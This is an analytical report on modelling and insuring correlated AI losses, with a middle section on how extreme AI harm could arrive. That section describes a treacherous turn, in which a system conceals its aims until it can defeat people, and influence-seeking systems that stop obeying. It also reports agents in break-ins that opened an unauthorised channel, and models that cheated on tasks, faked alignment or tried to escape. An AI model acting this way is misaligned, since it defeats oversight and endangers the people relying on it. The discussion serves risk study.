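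Verisk's *2025 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2025) shows how much regional pooling helps. Each year, insured losses have a 1% chance of exceeding $370 billion in North America, $87 billion in Europe, $59 billion in Latin America, $58 billion in Asia and $31 billion in Oceania. These thresholds add up to $605 billion, but the worldwide threshold is only $425 billion, because the regions rarely have their worst years together. Even the worldwide 1-in-250-year loss, $521 billion, is only 3.4 times the yearly average of $152 billion, whereas the 1-in-200-year loss in the mixed AI case is 30 times the average.

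### What an AI model would need

Nobody can yet fill in the same steps for AI with much confidence, starting with the event list. CyberCube builds its list of cyber catastrophes from four components: an attacker, a method, a shared technology and the resulting losses. As Laux and colleagues explain, AI could be any of these components, and an AI system can do harm by accident while working as designed. An AI event list would therefore have to include ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, and there is no long record of how often a mistake affects thousands of firms.

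AI failures also have no standard measure of intensity, as storms have in wind speed. A useful measure might combine how often the system is wrong, how long the fault lasts and what the system can do without approval. Benchmark scores may not reliably show how often a system is wrong. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that tests increasingly shape the models they are supposed to evaluate, which can inflate the scores, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

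Exposure is easier to measure in principle, since firms could disclose which AI systems they use and for what. AIUC and its co-authors found that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depends on the same model providers, clouds or data sources, or which agents exchange information. They also expect that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies that neither include nor exclude AI explicitly. With such policies, even an insurer that could forecast the damage perfectly might not know how much of it it would have to pay for.

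To build a damage function, insurers would need to know what a supermarket loses for each hour without its ordering software, and what it loses for each hour that the software places wrong orders. The two amounts could be very different, and there are few claims to estimate either from. There has also been no worldwide AI disaster to test the finished model against.

Insurers may be able to estimate the loss even without much history. AIUC and its co-authors say that nuclear insurers had learned to rate the risk of incidents quite accurately by the 1970s despite having little data. They give much of the credit to engineers who inspected the plants. The comparison supports testing AI systems directly, but nuclear insurers covered few plants, which changed slowly, while an AI insurer might have 10,000 customers who change their software every month.

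### Published scenarios

Without a tested model, insurers rely on scenarios. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has published several about shared technology. *Counting the cost* (Maynard, 2017) describes an attack in which activists tamper with the software that divides a cloud provider's machines among customers. *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy* (Lloyd's, 2018) covers the loss of a leading provider for three to six days. Lloyd's (2023) describes a cyberattack on a major payment system. Unlike AIUC's 2026 estimate, none of these three scenarios concerns a failure of AI.

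| Scenario | Date | Estimated loss | What the loss includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a cloud provider | July 2017 | $4.6 billion (large) to $53.1 billion (extreme) | Direct expenses |
| Cloud provider offline for 3–6 days | January 2018 | $15 billion | Losses to US businesses |
| Attack on a payment system | October 2023 | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion | World output lost over five years |
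| AI catastrophe | July 2026 | About $100 billion | Direct damage |

These estimates aren't directly comparable in size because they count different losses. The payment figures are mostly lost economic output, while the 2017 figures leave out injuries, property damage and lost customers. The individual estimates are also uncertain. Maynard's extreme case has a 95% range from $15.6 billion to $121.4 billion, depending partly on which organisations the attack hits and how long it lasts.

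The estimates are also old. Actuarial Review calls the 2017 figures "somewhat dated". Insurance Business cites industry assessments that one technology provider's outage in November 2025 cost $5 billion to $15 billion. If those assessments are even roughly right, the 2018 estimate of $15 billion for several days without a leading cloud provider is probably too low for today's economy.

The best-known figure from the payment scenario is $3.5 trillion, an average over three versions of the attack. Lloyd's gives the versions probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%, which add up to 3.94%. Multiplying that total by $3.5 trillion gives the expected loss that Lloyd's reports, about $140 billion. Actuarial Review calls the $3.5 trillion loss a 1-in-30-year event, but that is the probability of the mildest version, which costs $2.2 trillion.

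Even the correct probabilities are ambiguous. Lloyd's describes 3.32% as the chance over the next five years but also labels it "1 in 30-year". A 3.32% chance over five years is about 0.67% a year, or 1 in 150, so an insurer that used the wrong reading would misstate the annual probability by a factor of five.

The payment scenario can't show whether such a disaster would be regional or global, because Lloyd's assumed it would be global. Lloyd's uses what it calls an aggregating model, in which one event has effects around the world, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. For a volcanic eruption, it uses a model that treats each country's disaster separately. Losses in the payment scenario are still uneven, with North America and Europe bearing about 61% and Africa about 1%.

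Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* also gives reasons why the attack might fail to spread. Most payment companies run their own software and may share few dependencies, and they separate card payments from transfers between banks. An attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to get past these barriers, which could justify lower estimates of the probability of a trigger or the share of firms it hits.

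### Where the $100 billion comes from

AIUC has a commercial interest in large estimates because it certifies and insures AI agents (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and help to sell new policies (PYMNTS, *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*). The co-authors include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, but AIUC says that being listed as an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

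A larger weakness is that AIUC and its co-authors assume the $100 billion loss rather than deriving it from a model of a particular event. They argue that a disaster of that size could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, but leave detailed catastrophe scenarios to future research. Rosanes calls the figure a risk scenario, not a forecast, and it can't serve as a 1-in-200-year loss because it has no probability attached.

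If each affected firm lost $1 million, a $100 billion loss would take failures at 100,000 firms. If one outage reached 70,000 organisations, as CyberCube estimated for Amazon's 2025 outage, they would have to lose an average of about $1.4 million each. Most wouldn't lose that much in an outage of a few hours, so reaching $100 billion would require lasting damage, much longer disruption or a few enormous losses.

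The step from $100 billion in direct damage to several trillion dollars is less well supported. AIUC's main precedent is the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which insurers withdrew terrorism cover, halting construction projects and grounding aircraft. AIUC and its co-authors cite figures of $56 billion in direct losses of life and property and about $150 billion in total once lost output is included, both in 2026 dollars, which makes the total 2.7 times the direct damage. For the hypothetical AI disaster, several trillion dollars would be at least twenty times the direct damage. They also compare the disaster with cyber scenarios in which losses reach trillions, and they fear that companies would abandon AI and investors would pull out. That could happen, but the 2001 attacks are weak evidence for a multiplier of twenty.

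### Working backwards from the reserve

An insurer that can't estimate the probability of a trigger can still calculate how large a trigger it could survive. Suppose the insurer of the 10,000 firms has $1 billion available for claims. It can pay for the year's ordinary failures and a trigger that hits up to about 9% of the firms, or 900. It can then check whether any single provider, model or update could make more than 900 firms fail together.

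Customers can help answer that question, though they can't say how likely a bad update is. If 20% of the firms depend on one model, and a third of those couldn't work around a serious fault in it, the fault would hit 6.7% of the firms and cost about $750 million, which the insurer would survive. If 30% of the firms depended on the model and nothing else changed, the cost would be about $1.08 billion, and the insurer would run out of money.

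## Judging the most extreme cases

An insurer can plan around a $1 billion reserve because it expects to still be operating when it has to pay claims. After an event that killed millions of people or ended human control over society, there might be no working insurer or government to pay anyone. In such cases, reserves matter less than whether some regions would still have enough hospitals, electricity and public order to help the rest.

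Writers on extreme AI harm disagree about how it would arrive. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an online excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a takeover by one system far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a similar view in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a chain of failures among many automated systems in *What failure looks like* (2019). Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes smaller harms that build up until society collapses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect serious harms that society's defences can limit.

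The last column below is an inference from each account.

| Account | Where the harm starts | How it would become global | Who could still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single takeover | One developer's system | The system becomes strong enough to defeat everyone | Nobody |
| Chain of failures | A local shock, such as a war or cyberattack | Automated systems elsewhere meet unfamiliar conditions and fail too | Regions that rely less on automation |
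| Gradual build-up | Separate harms in many societies | A trigger strikes when all of them are already weak | Very few regions |
| Contained disasters | Wherever someone uses a faulty system or misuses a good one | Defences would have to fail in many places at once | Most other regions |

### A single takeover

Bostrom's story begins with ordinary accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing and a military drone firing at civilians. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A research group then tests a much more general system in a sealed environment, where it behaves better as its intelligence grows. The researchers release it, and once it is strong enough, it turns on them. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

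For harm to spread from one laboratory to the whole world, an AI system must have aims that conflict with people's and hide them during testing. It must then gain access to equipment and money outside the laboratory. Finally, it needs what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that any attempt to stop the system would fail. The harm would be global because a system that could defeat every government at once would have no reason to confine itself to one region.

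The final step is the most open to doubt. Several companies sell advanced models, and a system only slightly ahead of the others would face defenders with tools almost as good. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make the clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down. That is plausible for a system that already has an enormous lead, but it doesn't explain how a system would get that lead without first passing through a stage where it could attack but would probably lose.

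If that stage lasted several years, people would have many chances to catch a failed attempt, but if it lasted a few days, they might have none. Christiano thinks things probably won't go wrong through a single takeover, but he says he would expect something closer to one if AI progressed fast enough.

### A chain of failures

In Christiano's account, people have handed much of the work of companies, police forces and armies to AI systems. Some of these systems seek influence, because training favors systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well to gain it. They behave well for as long as doing so helps them gain influence. A few fail badly during this time, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears.

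Then a local shock occurs, perhaps a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few automated systems respond badly and make it worse. Other systems face conditions unlike those in their training, so they fail too, and frightened people make further mistakes. Once society can no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems gain more by preparing for the aftermath than by cooperating, and many of them stop following instructions. Christiano calls the result a "correlated automation failure".

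This account requires systems in distant regions to depend on one another and people to be unable to take over the systems' work, but it doesn't require any single system to be stronger than everyone else. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argues that large numbers of fast, expert AI systems could make the world hard for people to follow. People might also automate the work of understanding each new use of AI, which would leave them with even less knowledge to fall back on.

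The weakest step in the account is the one from a local shock to failures in distant regions. In the October 2026 survey, few British financial firms gave their agents broad autonomy, so a person could still step in at most of them. The cheating among Vaid's agents also didn't spread on every task. We can infer little from either finding about a future in which armies and police forces run on AI, so the account describes a danger that would grow with automation.

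Extreme harm could also be limited to some countries. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman imagines AI systems, including robot armies, taking over the United States and China while Japan's systems stay under human control. This could happen if several centres of power were closely matched and some learned to make their AI trustworthy in time. But Japan could hardly rescue two superpowers, so even this outcome would differ from a regional disaster that other countries can help repair.

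Shulman thinks such in-between outcomes are probably unstable. People with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo much of the damage, while people who had lost that ability would lose nearly everything. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Harms that build up

Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040. Tailored propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. None of these harms would end civilisation on its own.

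An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts electricity on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust the news or their governments resist efforts to restore order. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This scenario requires the smaller harms to do lasting damage in many societies over the same years, and a trigger to hit those societies before they recover. It shows why an attack on three continents could do far more harm if the societies it hit were already weak. It doesn't explain how a local trigger would become global, because such an attack is already a global event.

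The most questionable assumption is that societies suffer damage faster than they repair it. Suppose AI does 4 points of damage to a society every year, and the society collapses when the total passes 50. If it repairs 20% of the existing damage each year, the total levels off at 4/0.2, or 20 points, and the society survives. If it repairs only 5%, the total heads towards 80 and passes 50 after 20 years. Kasirzadeh argues that accumulated harm also weakens a society's ability to correct itself, which would lower the repair rate over time. Nobody has measured either rate, and Kasirzadeh says the next step is to build and test models of how such harms interact.

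Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that today's world is much more tightly connected. The example given is COVID-19, which grew from a health crisis in one region into a worldwide emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread between regions, but weaker evidence for permanent collapse, since governments kept functioning throughout.

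### Disasters that defences contain

Narayanan and Kapoor think companies won't trust an AI system with important decisions until it has handled less important ones well. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for signs of deception.

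They also want most defences to be outside the model. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and well-protected infrastructure is harder for either to attack. If one defence misses a threat, another may catch it.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a country that regulates AI use badly will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, whose accidents hurt people locally and led many countries to turn against it. But this point covers only accidents, and they make it while discussing whether countries will race to weaken their safety rules. Their paper leaves out military AI, and this argument also leaves out cyberattacks on other countries. Given these limits and their warning that many applications could share one model's weaknesses, their account does not rule out a global event.

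An accident could become an extreme global event only if a faulty system passed its early tests, received important permissions in many countries and got through the defences in each. The weakest part of the argument that this won't happen is the assumption that those defences would fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about AI safety techniques, where several layers of protection help only if they don't all fail under the same conditions. As with the three vendors whose products shared a foundation model, even a small chance of a common failure can outweigh the benefit of separate layers.

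The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it under control without first making its aims trustworthy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

The evidence on speed is mixed. Ramp's payment records show that companies can start buying AI very quickly, but the British survey suggests that they are much slower to let it act alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends mainly on how soon companies allow that.

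### A pandemic and a blackout

An engineered pandemic is the clearest example of extreme harm that could begin in one place but would spread. AI could make one more likely by helping people do work that used to require rare expertise. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), advanced systems have already shown they can do this. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker would still need dangerous materials and equipment, so existing controls on these would work against attackers who use AI. They agree with a long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics.

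A provider can withdraw a faulty update, but once a disease is spreading, switching off the AI model that helped create it wouldn't cure anyone or stop it from spreading further. COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths worldwide, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*.

A pandemic takes weeks or months to cross the world, so it isn't a global event if that means one that does harm within hours or days. The delay gives distant regions some time, and limiting travel can add a little more. If infections double every four days and a country blocks 90% of travellers from the affected region, the flow of infected travellers falls to a tenth, but it returns to its old level after 3.3 doublings, or about 13 days. The country can use those days to prepare hospitals. Keeping a disease out altogether requires much stricter limits, which are easier for an island than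 for a country with busy land borders.

Unlike a pathogen, a blackout doesn't reproduce. In 2015, attackers hacked three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. A longer blackout could kill many people by stopping hospitals and water pumps, and it could spread to neighbouring networks through shared power lines. But a country on another continent would still have electricity and could send generators and engineers. During a pandemic, the same country might need all its doctors and hospital beds for its own patients.

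The difference also affects how much a region's own defences protect it. Suppose attackers make one attempt in each of 50 countries, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If they are attacking power grids, they black out an average of 0.5 countries. If they are trying to start a pandemic, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, and the disease may then reach all 50 countries. A country with excellent controls on dangerous materials could still suffer because another country's controls failed.

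Grid attacks could have a similar reach if many electricity companies used the same vulnerable control software, or if AI let one group attack hundreds of networks at once. The attackers in Kasirzadeh's scenario must have had an advantage like this, since they hit three continents at the same time. But the blackouts would end as engineers restored each network, and they would not spread back to restored networks from those still down.

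### Whether copies fail together

Computer programs are easy to copy, so one flawed model could run in many countries at once. *Without specific countermeasures* describes a company that trains a single model, called Alex, and deploys many copies of it. If training gave Alex a hidden aim that conflicted with its developer's wishes, every copy would have that aim too.

*Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* applies a similar argument to later models. Researchers call an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its developers intend. The essay argues that if advanced systems are very similar to one another, whether the first one is aligned will probably determine, or at least closely match, whether later ones are. A mistake in the first system could therefore be repeated in later ones.

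Identical copies can behave differently because they receive different instructions and permissions. As with the Fahrenheit fault, the harm depends on what each copy can do without approval. A copy of Alex that only summarises documents can't move money or open a dam.

Permissions protect less well against a model with harmful aims than against one that makes mistakes. A model that seeks control might look for a way around the manager who has to approve its changes, while one that merely confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius would not. Some of the OpenAI agents in the 2026 break-ins found an unauthorised way to exchange messages. Copies of a model might not even need to communicate, because if they all decided in the same way when to act, one widely reported event could lead them to act at the same time.

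Rival developers are another source of variety. Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of producing a model with a dangerous hidden aim. If those risks are independent, the chance that all three models have one is 0.1%. But if half of each developer's risk comes from a training method that all three use, the chance rises to about 5%. Hacker and colleagues treat failures across several models as a separate level of systemic risk, including parallel or coordinated failures among many autonomous agents.

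More variety isn't always safer, however. If each of the three models independently has a 10% chance of having a dangerous aim, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If all three developers used one identical model, it would be 10%. In Bostrom's account, one such system could be enough to defeat everyone, so variety would increase the danger unless the other two models could help people stop it. Christiano describes a catastrophe in which many systems fail together, which variety could prevent by keeping some of them working.

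The argument from copies is therefore strong evidence that a hidden flaw could exist in many regions at once, but much weaker evidence that all the copies could do serious harm on the same day. A reply to the essay on homogeneity adds that similar systems needn't become dangerous suddenly, because their combined abilities could grow step by step, as a single system's could. In that case, some early attempts to cause harm might fail publicly and give people time to respond.

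### Whether smaller disasters come first

*The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* describes many people's hope that AI will cause smaller disasters before a really big one, and that governments will then bring in the rules that safety campaigners want. Campaigners call these smaller disasters warning shots.

If disasters came at random, it would be reasonable to hope for a smaller one before an extreme one. Suppose smaller AI disasters happen on average once in ten years and extreme ones once in a hundred, independently of each other. The chance that a smaller one comes first is then about 91%. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives further reasons to expect this. AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, and their progress may be slow, so a badly aligned system could reveal itself before it was able to do irreversible damage.

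In Bostrom's treacherous turn, disasters would not occur at random. A system that behaved well until it could win would cause no smaller disaster of the relevant kind first, and its good behaviour would reassure people. Bostrom also suggests that a system might malfunction on purpose to give engineers false confidence in its successor.

Good behaviour in tests should reassure a developer less if a model could hide its aims well. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its new model is concealing a dangerous aim at 10%, and the model then behaves well in 1,000 tests. If a concealing model would reveal the aim in 1% of tests, it would have only a 0.004% chance of passing them all, so the developer can almost rule out concealment. If it would reveal the aim in 0.1% of tests, it would have a 37% chance of passing them all, and the estimated chance of concealment falls only to about 4%. If it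 would never reveal the aim, the estimate stays at 10% however many tests the developer runs.

Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which current models cheated on programming tasks, pretended to share their developers' aims or tried to escape during laboratory tests. These cases are evidence against the idea that AI systems will hide every dangerous tendency until they can win. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that developers respond by retraining a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Such retraining could make a hidden aim harder to detect without removing it, so passing later tests would be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

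Good safety work could have a similar side effect. Christiano points out that if people handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that shows how serious the problem has become.

Even a clear disaster wouldn't guarantee a useful response. A comment on *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* relays the writer Gwern's argument that calling an event a warning shot is an interpretation, and that other people may see the same event as a small bug with an easy fix. In Bostrom's example, engineers respond to truck crashes by concluding that they need smarter AI.

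*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* sets out eight conditions that an event would have to meet to serve as a warning shot. For example, it would have to happen early enough, and people would have to notice it, blame AI and turn against further development. A pandemic would get people's attention, but they might never learn that AI had played a part. Scientists still haven't settled the origin of COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza. People could more easily connect AI with an attack on infrastructure, but they might respond by buying more AI for defence.

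If these conditions are uncertain, the chance of meeting all of them falls quickly. Suppose there is a 91% chance that a smaller disaster comes first, a 50% chance that people blame AI for it, and a 50% chance that they then take measures that would prevent the extreme one. The chance of a useful warning is 0.91 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 23%. The two 50% figures are invented, but even at 80% each, the result is only 58%. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* concludes that there may well be no warning that produces an adequate response. Its support for an immediate halt to the development of more powerful AI is a motive to argue against waiting, but the argument that a useful warning requires several separate conditions doesn't depend on that position.

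People have sometimes learned from disasters and sometimes failed to. Investigators study every plane crash in detail, and American regulators have kept fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers identified the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers couldn't do the same, because nobody understands how a model works inside as well as those engineers understood their spacecraft.

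Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that COVID-19 didn't lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although experts couldn't rule out a laboratory leak as its source. Governments can also respond strongly but act against the wrong target. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which the two writers describe as largely unrelated to the attacks. The reaction to nuclear accidents is more encouraging for people who want tighter rules, since it slowed a powerful industry in many countries.

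These examples suggest that smaller disasters help most when investigators can find the cause and similar accidents would otherwise keep happening. Driverless trucks and faulty hospital software probably meet both conditions, but a system that conceals its aims until it can win meets neither. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system will appear, but they still want early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers. These measures would also help people who fear that one will appear.

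### One probability for several kinds of disaster

Estimates of extreme risk often combine outcomes that a planner needs to separate. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a researcher thinks the loss of all human power, followed by extinction, could be more likely than not. The researcher says this could happen quickly, through an AI system that escapes control, or gradually, as people lose influence, but gives one overall judgement for both routes. A civil-protection planner would need separate figures, because emergency supplies might help some regions through a sudden collapse but would do nothing about a slow loss of political power.

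Narayanan and Kapoor object to using any such number to set policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more. Splitting an estimate into regional and global parts would add a second judgement with no better basis than the first.

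A planner can still check the conditions that each account depends on. Christiano's chain of failures becomes more plausible as more armies, police forces and companies let AI act with no person able to step in. Kasirzadeh's gradual collapse becomes more plausible if societies take longer to recover from each new harm. Bostrom's takeover is harder to monitor, since a system good at hiding would look the same as a safe one. How far the leading developer is ahead of its rivals would be a better sign than the number of accidents, because a takeover by a single system depends on that lead.

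## Deciding who can bear the loss

How far an AI failure spreads largely determines who can pay for it, as long as insurers and governments survive. Premiums from unaffected companies can cover one chatbot's mistake, and reinsurers and national taxpayers can cover a failure confined to one province. When one model fails everywhere, the people who pay those premiums and taxes have losses of their own. Unless somebody has already set money aside, whoever was harmed bears most of the cost.

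### Six tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out the conditions a risk should meet before private insurers can cover it. Leung and colleagues condensed them into six tests and applied them to individual AI risks, including false statements by a chatbot and the failure of a widely used foundation model. They didn't score a regional disaster, so the middle column below is an inference based on an AI failure that cuts off one province's electricity.

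| Test | One chatbot error | Regional disaster | Failure of a widely used model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loss happen by chance? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can insurers estimate how likely and how costly it is? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Are losses independent? | Yes | Between regions, but not within one | No |
| Does the largest possible loss have a limit? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can customers afford the premium? | Yes | Yes, with reinsurance | No |
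| Is the loss free of intent or carelessness by the customer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot's perfect score is slightly too high. CSIS points out that AI losses have ranged from the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which makes an average almost meaningless. But a copyright settlement has little to do with a chatbot's false statements, so an insurer needn't price the two together. It can also cap what it pays on each policy. Leung and colleagues found eight insurance products whose sellers publicly claim to cover false statements by chatbots, although the researchers looked at marketing material, not contracts.

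A model failure doesn't pass the independence test, because every company that relies on the model gets the fault at the same time. An insurer can still limit its total loss by capping each policy, so Leung and colleagues overstate the problem for insurers that do this when they say the largest possible loss has no limit because the number of users keeps growing. An insurer that has sold 10,000 policies with a $1 million cap on each can lose at most $10 billion on them, but it can't afford to keep that much in reserve.

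Correlated failures also make the premium too high. In the earlier example of 10,000 firms, the insurer would need about $10,000 a year from each firm if failures were independent, and about $100,000 if one event could hit them all. Few firms would pay that much. In the Geneva Association survey that CSIS cites, more than two-thirds of corporate insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover of generative AI, which is at least $5,000 extra for a firm whose policies cost $50,000. Anything that made failures more independent would also make the insurance cheaper.

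An insurer can fail these tests even if none of its policies are called model-failure cover. Suppose it sells 10,000 chatbot policies that each pass all six tests, and 6,000 of the customers use the same model. If an update made that model invent refund policies, the insurer would receive 6,000 claims in a week. It would have taken on the risk in the table's last column while believing it had covered only the risk in the first.

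### Whether a model failure differs from a storm

Leung and colleagues argue that reinsurers can handle standard correlated losses, such as hurricanes, pandemics and power cuts, because they have an outside trigger, such as a named storm, and because the damage rises with something measurable, such as wind speed. They argue that a model failure is different because it has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity.

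The point about the trigger isn't convincing. A customer can't stop a provider's bad update, just as it can't stop a storm, and Leung and colleagues rely on this themselves when they say model failure passes the last test. The real difference is that the provider could have prevented the update. If anything, that should help insurers, because they can charge less to customers whose provider tests its updates carefully.

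The lack of a severity scale is a more serious problem, but it may not be permanent. Modellers can already measure how long an outage lasts, and they could develop the combined measure suggested earlier for wrong answers.

CSIS counts pandemics among the risks that ordinary reinsurance can't handle, so they don't fit the comparison well either. A worldwide model failure looks much less unusual compared with a pandemic than with a hurricane.

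According to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the reinsurance broker warned that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and jurisdictions at the same time, whereas natural catastrophes have clearer boundaries in place and time. Hill and Pocock's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* mentions that Gallagher Re worked on its report with MIT and Testudo. Testudo sells AI insurance, so it may benefit from such warnings, but the contrast still holds. Insurers can apply storm modellers' methods to AI, but they can't assume that most regions will escape the losses.

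### Exclusions and silence

The quickest way for an insurer to deal with a risk it can't pool is to stop covering it. In January 2026 the data company Verisk introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The exclusions remove cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation when generative AI causes them. More than 80% of American property and casualty policies use Verisk's standard forms, according to Hinton's account of the RAND study, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the exclusions.

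CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, most of them with Verisk's wording, and that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plan to apply the exclusion. The insurer W.R. Berkley went much further than Verisk and filed wording that removes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a company could lose its coverage because the other side's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

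All these exclusions are defined by the cause of a loss, but a loss is hard to insure when it hits many policyholders at once. A shop whose chatbot defames one person would lose its cover along with the 6,000 companies hit by a single bad update. Insurers could easily pool the shop's loss, so the exclusion removes cover they could have provided.

RAND's researchers, Romanosky and Robinson, divided insurers into three groups. Some, including Berkley, exclude AI losses. Others, including Munich Re, AXA XL and Coalition, expressly cover some of them. The largest group's policies neither exclude nor expressly cover them, although RAND identified this group's members by elimination. According to Hinton's summary, RAND judged that this silence leaves customers a chance of being paid and makes a dispute more likely. In February 2026, for instance, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's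 insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Those claims weren't about generative AI, but the ruling shows that an old policy may not cover a new kind of lawsuit.

Silence also makes it harder for insurers to add up their exposure. In September 2026, AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI losses: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at a critical AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that each involves different policies, but that the two companies didn't say which. A single model failure could therefore produce claims in several departments of one insurer, as NotPetya did, with most of its cost falling on property policies.

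Cyber insurers have been less inclined to withdraw. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted in Claims Journal, describes insurers reviewing their policy wording after several developers disclosed break-ins by their models. Cyber Daily reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are considering whether a rogue agent counts as a cyber criminal. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine says leading cyber insurers now state that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure. This helps a company whose systems an agent breaks into more than one whose model gives wrong answers without a break-in.

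Clearer policy wording can also come with lower limits on payouts. The broker Assured (2026) says the *Financial Times* reported that QBE and Beazley were introducing sublimits for certain AI losses, such as those from unauthorised use of a company's AI systems and fines for misusing AI. Neither sublimit would restrict what the insurers owe if a provider failed and thousands of customers claimed at once.

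CSIS wants regulators to set a deadline for insurers to declare, for each kind of policy, whether it covers AI losses, excludes them or is unclear. Lloyd's began a similar exercise for cyber losses in 2019. The declarations would probably lead to some new exclusions, but customers would find out about the gaps before they had a claim, and insurers could at least start adding up their exposure to AI losses.

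In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies already cover much of this liability, and that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They are probably right about chatbot errors and other separate losses. But the growth of cyber insurance is weak evidence about worldwide failures, because cyber insurers have never had to pay for a very large one. They paid only about a tenth of the insured cost of NotPetya, and waiting periods spared them much of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage.

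### How much cover exists

Specialist insurers that expressly cover AI usually pay no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. That would have been enough to cover Arup's loss, but AI developers need far more and can't get it. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay the authors who sued it. Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of that settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

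In the prospectus for its share offering, made public in October 2026, Anthropic similarly warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A prospectus is a poor guide to how likely a disaster is, because a company's lawyers list every danger they can think of to protect it from shareholders' lawsuits. But the warning is plausible as a statement about size, since ten thousand losses as large as Arup's would use up a third of the world's reinsurance capital, as calculated earlier.

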